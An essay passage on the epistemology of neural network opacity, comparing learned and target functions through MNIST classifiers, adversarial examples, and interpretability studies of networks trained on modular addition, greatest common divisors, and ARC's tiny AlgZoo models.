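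Calling a label wrong presupposes a right answer, so wrong labels don't cast doubt on the target function. Ambiguous images are a more serious problem. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti et al., 2023) uses a generative network to create a collection of them by blending pairs of MNIST digits. Anyone can also make one by hand, by taking a 4 with an open top and filling in, one at a time, the twenty or so white pixels that would close it, until the image looks like a 9. A function gives each image exactly one digit, so a single pixel has to change the answer from 4 to 9. Readers would disagree about which pixel that is, and the same reader might choose a different one on another day.

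Räz and Beisbart's classifier assigns one of the ten digits to every image, even an image of static, for which none of them is correct. Adding an eleventh answer, "no digit", would deal with static, but then someone would have to decide how badly written a 5 can be before it counts as a scribble.

These images therefore have no single target function. Many functions agree on every clear digit and differ on the unclear ones, and nothing in the practice of reading numerals selects one of them. Complexity is not the reason, since a person with unlimited time and memory could label all 10²³⁶ images but would still have to stipulate labels for the borderline cases. The factorial has no borderline cases, because the two clauses of its definition fix every value.

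### The learned function written out

The learned function, like the factorial, leaves no borderline cases open. Consider a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units (hidden because it lies between the inputs and the outputs), and ten output units. If x₁ to x₇₈₄ are the pixels, this is the whole function:

hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + wⱼ,₁x₁ + … + wⱼ,₇₈₄x₇₈₄), for j = 1 to 100

zₖ = cₖ + vₖ,₁h₁ + … + vₖ,₁₀₀h₁₀₀, for k = 0 to 9

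answer = the digit k with the largest zₖ

The hidden layer has 784 × 100 = 78,400 weights and 100 biases. The output layer has 100 × 10 = 1,000 weights and 10 biases. That makes 79,510 parameters in total. A network of this size can label about 98 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly.

The learned function has a formula of fixed length, which takes exactly 79,400 multiplications for every image. The factorial's product gets longer as n grows, and from n = 79,402 onwards the simple factorial routine does more multiplications than the network. So neither having a formula nor the amount of work needed for one value can be what separates the two functions.

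The factorial and the classifier do differ in how much a person has to be told. The factorial's definition contains no number except 1. The network's formula is useless without the values of its 79,510 parameters, which would fill about 250 printed pages. Other values can give the same function, because reordering the 100 hidden units along with their weights doesn't change any answer. There are 100! such orders. Søgaard mentions this as a reason it can be hard to tell whether two networks compute the same function.

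The function is also harder to reason about than a single weighted sum. For a given image, some hidden units output a positive number and the rest output zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, each of the ten final totals is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with weights that can be calculated exactly by algebra. But the function uses different weighted sums for each combination of positive and zero outputs, and 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

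Whether the function is "extremely complex", as Räz and Beisbart put it, depends on what it is compared with. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes up about 2.5 million bits. A typical assignment of digits to all the black-and-white images would need more than 10²³⁶ bits. The learned function is extraordinarily simple compared with such an assignment, but enormous compared with the factorial. The comparison with the factorial matters here because the question is what a person can take in. However, 2.5 million bits is only an upper limit on the function's description length.

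### Open to inspection, but too long to survey

Some writers deny that anything about such a network is hidden. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, reports that networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight can be inspected and a computer can work out every output. An article in Communications of the ACM calls deep learning a "white box", and AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a talk abstract, begins by claiming that we know everything that goes on inside these networks. Guest and colleagues also belong to this group, as they hold that experts know how networks work because people built them.

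The digit network makes this view look strong. Its owner can see the whole rule, which is exact, and every step is school arithmetic. If the network labels a 7 as a 1, the owner can print out every product and sum that led to the answer. Nobody can produce such a record for a person who misreads a digit. Søgaard makes a similar comparison with a doctor who may have let a patient's bushy eyebrows influence a diagnosis and has no reliable way of finding out. By this standard, people know the learned function better than the target function.

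In one respect they know the classifier even better than the factorial. The network can take only finitely many black-and-white images as input, so a long enough search would settle any question about its answers to them. But if Brocard's problem about factorials has no further solutions, no search can establish that.

Duede replies that the numbers have no intelligible meaning. In an ordinary statistical model of house prices, each coefficient belongs to a familiar feature. The coefficient for floor area, for example, is the amount an extra square metre adds to the price. In the digit network, a hidden unit has 784 weights, one for each pixel. When displayed as a picture, these weights often look like blotches rather than any part of a numeral. The *Communications of the ACM* article similarly says that people cannot fit the results into familiar concepts.

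In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) add a reply about length. They accept that the weights can be inspected but deny that anyone can survey them, and they call the transparency that remains numerically trivial. Being too long to survey is different from being unintelligible. A formula with five constants could be short enough to survey and still correspond to nothing that people have a word for, while a list of a million house prices is intelligible but too long for anyone to take in.

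However, a computation that is too long to survey can still give us knowledge, and Duede and Davey's main example, the four colour theorem, shows why. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to a check of 1,834 graphs, networks of points and lines that represent maps. The check took a computer more than a month. No mathematician has gone through it step by step, and every known proof still relies on a computer.

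The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematicians know the theorem only as people know the result of an experiment, because their argument needs the premise that carefully written programs are reliable. Duede and Davey side with another philosopher, Tyler Burge, who compared the computer with memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning can use it without first testing their memory. They infer the theorem from the remembered reasoning, not from a premise about memory. In the same way, Appel and Haken could rely on the computer because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster. At any moment they could have said which graph the computer was checking and what it was doing with that graph.

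Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network in place of the program. A mathematician trains it on graphs known to be colourable with four colours and graphs known not to be. It makes no mistakes on the test graphs, and within about a minute it classifies all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as colourable. Duede and Davey deny that this gives anyone mathematical knowledge, because nobody can say how the network assesses a graph. The network's result gives inductive evidence, like the announcements of a mathematical genius who has always been right but whose reasoning nobody can follow.

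The contrast makes it clearer that the length of the instructions matters, rather than the length of the computation. Appel and Haken's check was very long, but they had written down the procedure and understood it. People can know the result of a computation that they cannot survey, provided they can survey the instructions. The digit network runs in a fraction of a second, but the rule it follows is too long for anyone to understand as a whole.

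Whether Burge's argument covers the digit network's result depends on what the result is supposed to be. The program that runs the network does multiplications and additions that a clerk could do, and someone watching it can say which unit it has reached. The argument therefore seems to cover the statement that the learned function has the value 7 for a certain image, but it doesn't cover the statement that the image shows a 7, which is about the target function. Duede and Davey's mathematician also wants to know something about the target function, namely whether the graphs are colourable.

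Duede and Davey propose a remedy for mathematics. An opaque network can produce a proof, and a separate program that people understand can check it. A mathematician who accepts the checker's result has mathematical knowledge, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. In graph colouring, if the network supplied an actual colouring, a short program could check that every line in the graph joins points of different colours. This remedy does not work for handwritten digits, because a checker would need a definition of what makes an image a 7.

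### Small changes to an image

To support their claim about complexity, Räz and Beisbart point out that researchers sometimes cannot anticipate how the learned function's output will change after a slight change to the input. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network make a mistake. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy described a quick way to produce them in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015).

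Goodfellow and colleagues' method applies backpropagation, the calculation behind training, to the pixels of an image instead of the network's parameters. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed, finds whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the error, and changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. On MNIST, with brightness running from 0 to 1, they changed each pixel by 0.25. People can still read the altered digits, which look as if they were written on speckled grey paper. A network that made very few mistakes on the original test images misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

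Complexity may not be why these results surprised many researchers. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on a much simpler classifier that only had to tell 3s from 7s. It had 785 parameters, one weight per pixel and a bias, and classified each image by whether a single weighted sum was positive. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent.

The collapse happens because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.25 then moves the sum by about 0.025. But if the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.25 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, or does the reverse, the sum moves by 784 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 19.6. Anyone who has the weights can predict this for any image with one line of algebra. The simple classifier's learned function is therefore still fragile,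 even though it is about as well understood as a function of 784 variables can be.

An adversarial example is a mistake only by the standard of the target function. It shows that the learned function disagrees with human readers on an image very close to ones where they agree. This is a good reason not to rely on the network to compute the target function. It is much weaker evidence that people do not know the learned function, because a simple and fully understood function can differ from the target in the same way.

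Defences have improved a lot since then. Goodfellow and colleagues included altered images in the training and reduced the error on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), trained against a stronger attack that takes many small steps instead of one large one. Their network still labelled more than 89 per cent of the test images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel's value by up to 0.3. For some MNIST networks, researchers can prove for most test images that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer.

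This protection is narrow. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2019), Lukas Schott and colleagues found that Madry's network was easier to fool than an undefended network if the attacker changed a few pixels by a large amount instead of many pixels by a small amount. They also found that the defence did not do much better than rounding every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. In Räz and Beisbart's simplified version of MNIST, where pixels are already black or white, an attacker cannot make small changes of shade and has to flip whole pixels.

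Classifiers of photographs are harder to defend than classifiers of digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a classifier by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent accuracy under a standard set of attacks in 2024, although the attacker could change each colour value by only about 3 per cent of its range.

### Where the difficulty comes from

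Räz and Beisbart also say, in Creel's terms, that networks lack functional transparency, meaning that people do not know which algorithm a particular network carries out. But Sullivan's climate modeller doesn't know the factorial routine's algorithm either, so this cannot be the whole complaint.

Räz and Beisbart make the complaint more precise by comparing the network with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In Schelling's model, people live on the squares of a checkerboard and move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Sullivan uses it as a second example of a model whose implementation doesn't matter. Räz and Beisbart reply that the modeller chose the rule, that the rule corresponds to a simple story about why people move, and that scientists can use it to work out what the model will do. A network's rule comes from training and has too many parameters for anyone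 to reason with.

They therefore find that the network lacks a rule that people can use to draw conclusions without running the program. Fleisher names two features that could be responsible: AI systems are highly complex, and people train them instead of programming them.

Training alone can't explain why a learned classifier is hard to understand. As Søgaard points out, someone could in principle draw a network's parameters at random and happen to get exactly those of a trained one. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although one had never processed an example. People also don't always understand programs written by people. Creel's example is a climate model that grows over the years as modellers add sub-models, along with patches that make the parts work together but have no basis in theory. The modellers wrote every line and may still be unable to say what algorithm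 the whole model carries out. Training does explain why nobody starts out with an account of the learned function, since no one plans that function the way a programmer usually plans code before writing it.

Søgaard separates these matters by defining two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. Florian Boge had drawn a similar distinction in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022). His how-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and his what-opacity concerns what it has learned. Boge regards what-opacity as unique to deep neural networks. Søgaard doubts that inference-opacity is unique to them, since people commonly attribute it to other kinds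 of learned model.

Räz and Beisbart's claim about the learned function concerns inference-opacity, or what-opacity. Someone could have a log of every batch of images and every adjustment made during training and still not know how the finished network tells a 4 from a 9.

To find out what causes each kind of opacity, Søgaard considers five properties of neural networks: they have very many parameters, use continuous values, are nonlinear, have internal quantities with no fixed meaning, and learn from small batches in a particular order. The test is to add one property to a small model that everyone finds transparent and see whether the model becomes opaque. A small decision tree, which is a series of nested if-else questions, is nonlinear and easy to follow. An income tax that takes nothing below a threshold and a fixed share above it is also nonlinear and easy to follow, and it has the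 same bend as the hidden units of the digit network. Mass is a combination of volume and density, and people have no trouble using it as an intermediate quantity.

Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, as in a decision tree with a million nested questions. Learning from small batches is sufficient for training-opacity, unless the order is guaranteed to make no difference. None of the other three properties is sufficient for either kind of opacity. Søgaard also hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, and reports finding no counterexample in the literature. This supports Räz and Beisbart if complexity means size.

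But the test detects only properties that are sufficient on their own, and size may do its damage mainly in combination with nonlinearity. Consider a classifier with no hidden layer, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and picks the largest. For images of 100 × 100 pixels it has 100,010 parameters, more than the digit network has. Nobody can take in that many numbers. Yet one short formula gives the smallest uniform change that would turn an answer of 4 into an answer of 9, for any image whatever. Leaving aside the limits at pure black and pure white, it is the gap between the two sums divided by the total size of the differences between their weights:

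ε = (z₄ − z₉) / (|w₄,₁ − w₉,₁| + … + |w₄,₁₀₀₀₀ − w₉,₁₀₀₀₀|)

The digit network has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patches, and the same formula holds only within one of them. The attacker's changes to the image may switch hidden units on or off, which moves the image into another patch.

With the larger model, people can give a general answer to a question about inputs that nobody has run, but there is no comparably simple way to do this with the smaller one. The philosopher John Zerilli, whose view Duede adopts, makes a similar distinction. He calls large linear models intelligible, because people can work out what each part contributes, but not fathomable, because nobody can contemplate the whole at once. Søgaard objects that some nonlinear models are easy to understand, which is true of small ones. The two classifiers compared here suggest the more limited conclusion that the number of parameters largely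 determines whether a person can take in the rule, but how the parameters combine matters at least as much to what anyone can prove with it.

### Whether a network implements its learned function

Räz and Beisbart also question whether a network can implement its learned function at all, though they do not rely on this doubt. The learned function pairs each input with the network's output for that input, so it seems to be a property of the network, its input-output profile, rather than something the network carries out. Similarly, it would be odd to say that a stone rolling down a hill implements its path.

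The answer depends on what "network" refers to. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine learning systems are abstract mathematical objects, linked to the computers that run them but distinct from them. Like other software, they set the standard for whether a computer is running them correctly. If a faulty memory chip changes one weight and the computer answers 3 where the formula gives 8, the computer has made an error, even if the image shows a 3. On this view, the formula with its 79,510 numbers defines the learned function, and a computer implements that function if it gives the same answers as the formula.

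Engineers treat a trained network this way when they copy it onto a phone. They count the copy as correct if it gives the same answers as the original, including the mistakes. Some answers may still differ, because computers round numbers. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the usual floating-point format gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. If two digits are almost tied for an image, such a difference can change the answer. The engineers then have to say whether the learned function is the one exact arithmetic would give or the one the original computer gave.

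A computer can therefore implement a learned function, but this gives little support to Sullivan's comparison. The climate modeller can ignore the factorial routine because the factorial is defined independently of it. But only the parameters define the digit network's learned function, so someone who ignores them is left with the training images and the test score, which narrow the function down without determining it.

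## Trained networks whose function has been worked out

For some networks trained on arithmetic, researchers have found a definition of the learned function that is much shorter than the list of parameters. One such network adds whole numbers by a method from school trigonometry. Another was meant to find greatest common divisors but computes a different function that can be defined in one sentence.

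### Addition around a clock

Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because a clock starts over every 12 hours. This is addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 113. The inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

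Their main network is a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It turns each of the two input numbers into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. An attention stage combines the two lists, a layer of 512 hidden units processes the result, and the network then scores each of the 113 possible answers. The layer sizes imply about 227,000 parameters, nearly three times as many as in the digit network.

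The network has only 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs, and the researchers trained it on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

By the end of training the network made no mistakes, which follows from its reported error. The error for one pair is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If the network chooses a wrong answer, p is at most a half, so the error for that pair is at least 0.69. The average error on the roughly 8,900 pairs outside the training set was 0.00000024, so their errors add up to about 0.002, which is less than a single wrong answer would contribute.

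The learned function is therefore the same as the target function, which people know by a one-line definition, as they know the factorial. Anyone could have shown that the two functions match by running the network on every pair of inputs, without looking inside it. Nanda and colleagues also explained how the network gets its answers.

The network places the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30° further round than the last, and adding hours means adding angles. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. If w is the angle of one step, two identities give the coordinates for the sum:

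cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866, and 7 is at 210°, with cosine −0.866 and sine −0.5. For 8 + 7, the first identity gives a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with these values is 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

A third identity gives the score for each possible answer c:

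cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

In the example, 3 scores 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The correct answer always scores highest, because it is the only value of c for which the angle w(a + b − c) is zero or a whole number of turns.

With 113 positions on the circle, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five circles. Raising the answer by 1 moves it 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. An answer that is 8 too large still scores 0.998 on the first circle, because eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, but it scores −0.990 on the second. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and this wrong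 answer only about 1.4.

### The evidence for the trigonometric account

Nanda and colleagues found the circles by breaking each part of the network down into waves of different frequencies, a technique called Fourier analysis. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present in the embeddings to any real extent, and the later stages used five of these. The network produces 113 scores for each pair of inputs, or 1.4 million in total, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in them.

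A pattern like this could be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also altered the network. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing their outputs with the formula raised the error by 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the error by 70 per cent, so whatever the account leaves out was making the network slightly worse. Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies mostly differed.

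The researchers also looked for the five frequencies in copies of the network saved during training. The trigonometric method had been building up gradually from about the 1,400th pass, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy on these pairs jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated how to track a method's development during training. It also notes that they usually derive the measure from the finished network and then apply it to earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen.

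### Later corrections

Later researchers still find waves and circles but have revised much of the rest of the account. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), showed that networks of a very similar design often use another method, which they call the pizza. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the clock. The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. For 8 + 7 on the 12-hour clock, the halfway point is at 225°, and doubling gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock method has to multiply the embeddings together, whereas the pizza method only adds them.

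The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, such as 1 and 7, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction to double. With an odd number of positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and then the scores barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Using several circles helps, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

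Neither account explained how the hidden units do their part. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the hidden layer doubles the angle by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so in the pizza networks. Each hidden unit has its own offset angle φ and in effect contributes one thin rectangle under a curve. The network adds up the rectangles, which is a standard way to estimate an area, and calculus gives the exact area:

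∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score required for answer c. Yip and colleagues also found that the pizza formula accounted for only 86 per cent of the variation in a pizza network's scores, whereas the clock formula accounted for 98 per cent. They traced the discrepancy to a weaker set of waves at twice the main frequencies. These waves raise the score of the correct answer in just the cases where the two numbers are nearly opposite.

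*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm if we describe it more abstractly. The abstract description is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives conditions under which remainders identify a number. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves 2 on division by 3 and 3 on division by 4 is 11. In one pizza network that adds modulo 59, a group of hidden units responds to numbers about four apart, so it narrows down the answer roughly as a remainder would, and several groups together leave one candidate. Whether the two kinds of network share an algorithm therefore depends on how detailed a description of an algorithm has to be.

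Researchers have disagreed more sharply about a generalisation of the task. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine elements of other mathematical groups, for example to find the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as two shuffles in succession. They concluded that the trigonometric method is a special case of one that works for any finite group. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated their set-up for shuffles of five and six objects and reached different conclusions. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), both accounts left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained.

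These corrections concern the networks' algorithm and changed none of their outputs. Sullivan's climate modeller can safely ignore the algorithm in the case of the factorial. People knew throughout which function the modular addition networks compute, because they had a definition of it and could check every input.

### A network that computes a different function

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers to find it for pairs of numbers up to a million, or 10¹² possible pairs. The networks received each number as a string of digits, and one trained on base-10 digits gave the right answer for 84.7 per cent of random pairs.

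This accuracy is misleading, because small divisors are so common. About 61 per cent of random pairs have no common divisor larger than 1, and the share whose greatest common divisor is k is about 6/(π²k²). When Charton tested the network on equal numbers of pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100, it got only 13 of these values right:

1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80, 100

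The wrong answers followed a rule. For pairs whose greatest common divisor is at most 100, the network answers with the largest number on this list that divides both inputs. For 60 and 90 the correct answer is 30, but the only divisors of 30 on the list are 1, 2, 5 and 10, so the rule gives 10. In Charton's tests the network answered 10 for every pair whose greatest common divisor was 30. The test numbers were drawn uniformly from the first million, so these were mostly pairs of large numbers, such as 600,030 and 600,060. Numbers as small as 60 almost never came up, so applying the rule to 60 and 90 is an extrapolation.

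The numbers on the list are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. If the networks rely on final digits, changing the base should change the list, and Charton found that it does. In base 30, where the last digit also shows divisibility by 3, the network gets multiples of 3 such as 3, 6 and 9 right. In base 31, which is prime, it gets only 1 and 31 right.

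The rule also predicts each network's accuracy. If the list contains every product of the base's prime factors, the expected accuracy is the sum of 6/(π²k²) over the list:

| Base | Values right, from 1 to 100 | Measured accuracy | Accuracy predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 13 | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| 15 | 9 | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| 30 | 27 | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| 31 | 2 | 61.3% | 60.9% |

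Charton's appendix gives predictions of 88.6 per cent for base 10 and 80.3 per cent for base 15, which fit much less well than those in the table because the appendix's formula combines the contributions of different primes incorrectly. The predictions in the table use the same rule but work out the sum directly.

Charton reports that the networks give the same answer for 99.9 per cent of pairs with the same greatest common divisor. That is remarkably complete for a one-sentence rule, but an exception rate of one in a thousand would still mean a billion exceptions among the 10¹² pairs, and the rule does not identify them. The evidence also comes from a sample of test pairs, and nobody has checked every pair, which is easy to do for addition modulo 113.

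The number of parameters made almost no difference to accuracy. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters reached 93.3 per cent and one with 714 million reached 93.4 per cent. Nearly equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two networks compute the same function, but it would be a strange coincidence if the larger one followed a much more complicated rule and had almost the same success rate.

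The choice of training examples made a large difference. When Charton included many more small numbers, the base-10 network got 48 of the 100 values right, and the rule still held with a longer list. The list grows in steps during training, as the network learns a new prime or prime power and its products with numbers already on the list. Charton compares this to a sieve and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find a greatest common divisor.

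### From an account to a proof

A proof about a network would also cover inputs that nobody has tested. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how networks work to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

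These networks use a simple method. The attention stage gives each of the four numbers a share of the weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. The network then copies the numbers into its scores in proportion to their weight. If the inputs are 5, 20, 40 and 43, the 43 gets about 98 per cent of the weight and the highest score.

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a certain program, given the parameters of any network of this design, never returns a number higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in this run.

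The longest proof simply tries every input. A much shorter one uses the structure of the network. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. This leaves far fewer cases to check. Still shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on size. They treat the small remainder as an error and assume the worst about it. The guarantees get weaker as the proofs get shorter:

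| What the proof uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also a simplified account of attention | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next shortens the proof by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Some cruder proofs of about the same length guaranteed almost nothing. At a given length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely.

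Gross and colleagues attribute the weak guarantees to what they call structureless noise. The simplified account leaves a small error in each part of the network. In practice these errors mostly cancel out, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up, as the pixel changes did in the attack on the classifier of 3s and 7s. There may often be no short explanation, in which case a short proof with a strong guarantee may not exist.

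Yip and colleagues applied the same approach to the hidden layer of networks that add modulo 59. They used the positions and widths of the rectangles, rather than the individual input pairs, to calculate how far the sum of the rectangles could be from the true area. For their main network, this gave an upper bound on the relative error of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. The actual error, found by running every pair, was 3 to 5 per cent. A bound below 100 per cent shows that the account captures something real, but it is far from proving that the network adds correctly. The account also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in every hidden unit.

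Proofs of this kind can also help test rival accounts. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them as a measure of accuracy and simplicity, since an account that is wrong or long-winded leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* used such proofs on the disputed shuffling networks. The paper's account gave good guarantees for a large fraction of them, and many of the networks where the proof failed did not fit the account.

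### What the researchers knew in advance

These cases show that a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters can compute a function simple enough for someone to know, so a network's size alone cannot support Räz and Beisbart's conclusion. Charton's networks are the best example, because one sentence describes almost everything they do on the tested range, and making them thousands of times larger hardly affected their accuracy.

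A defender of Räz and Beisbart can reply that both tasks came from mathematics, so the researchers knew what kind of rule to look for. Anyone who knows that addition modulo 113 goes round in a circle has a reason to look for waves. Charton found the pattern in the wrong answers by sorting the input pairs by their greatest common divisor. Sorted by size, the same pairs would have given answers that looked erratic. Nobody knows a comparable quantity for sorting images of handwritten digits. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a small network with a single task.

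The reply is strongest for modular addition. Modular addition has a one-line definition, so a network trained until it makes no mistakes on it must have learned a simple function, however many parameters the network has. The only open question was how the network computes that function.

It is weaker for the greatest common divisor, because Charton's networks don't compute their target. Nobody designed the function they compute, and knowing Euclid's algorithm would not have helped anyone guess it. Charton drew the terms of the rule, such as "divides" and "prime factor of the base", from knowledge of the target, but found the rule itself through experiments.

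In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton (2025) later extended the method to a much less regular function, which jumps many steps ahead in a Collatz sequence. In this version of the sequence, each even number is halved, and each odd number is multiplied by 3, increased by 1 and then halved, so 7 leads to 11, 17, 26 and 13. Accuracy ranged from 25 per cent in base 3 to 99.7 per cent in bases 24 and 32. But in every base, the networks were almost always right on some classes of input and almost always wrong on the rest, and each class consisted of numbers with the same remainder on division by a power of 2. These remainders matter because a number's last binary digits determine how many odd steps come first. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, and its sequence has three odd numbers before the first even one.

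However, a known mathematical target does not always lead to a short rule. Charton also trained networks on examples in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 appeared equally often. The base-10 network still sorted pairs into classes by their divisibility by products of 2s and 5s, but its answer for a whole class could change from one round of training to the next. For pairs with no common divisor greater than 1, it answered 1 after round 266, mainly 11 or 19 after round 267, and 73 after round 268. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81 per cent to 6 and then 4 per cent over those rounds.

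With base 1000, even this pattern no longer held after 400 rounds. The network gave 18 different answers to pairs with no common divisor, none more than 13 per cent of the time, and Charton could no longer state a rule. The network kept improving, and by round 740 it got 95 of the 100 values right, compared with 13 for the original base-10 network. But it answered only 43 per cent of the pairs with no common divisor correctly, and Charton offers no rule for which ones.

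## Networks of 10 to 432 parameters and how far they are understood

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC offers them as test cases for attempts to understand neural networks completely. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next larger one that it studied closely has 432, about 1/500 as many as the network that adds modulo 113, and ARC has not been able to explain it.

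### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.3, 1.1, 0.7, the answer is the third position. A programmer can write this target function in a few lines of code that track the two largest numbers so far and their positions.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read the sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Such a network keeps a list h of d hidden values and updates it after each number. If the sequence is x₀ to xₙ₋₁, this is the whole function:

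h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = max(0, Ahₜ + uxₜ), for t = 0 to n − 1

scores = Chₙ

answer = the position with the highest score

Here u is a list of d weights, one for each hidden unit. A is a d × d table of weights from the old hidden values to the new ones, and C is an n × d table that turns the final hidden values into one score per position. There are no biases, so the number of parameters is d + d² + nd, or d(1 + d + n):

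| Hidden units (d) | Length of sequence (n) | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 × 27 = 432 | 95.3% |

The accuracy is for sequences of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

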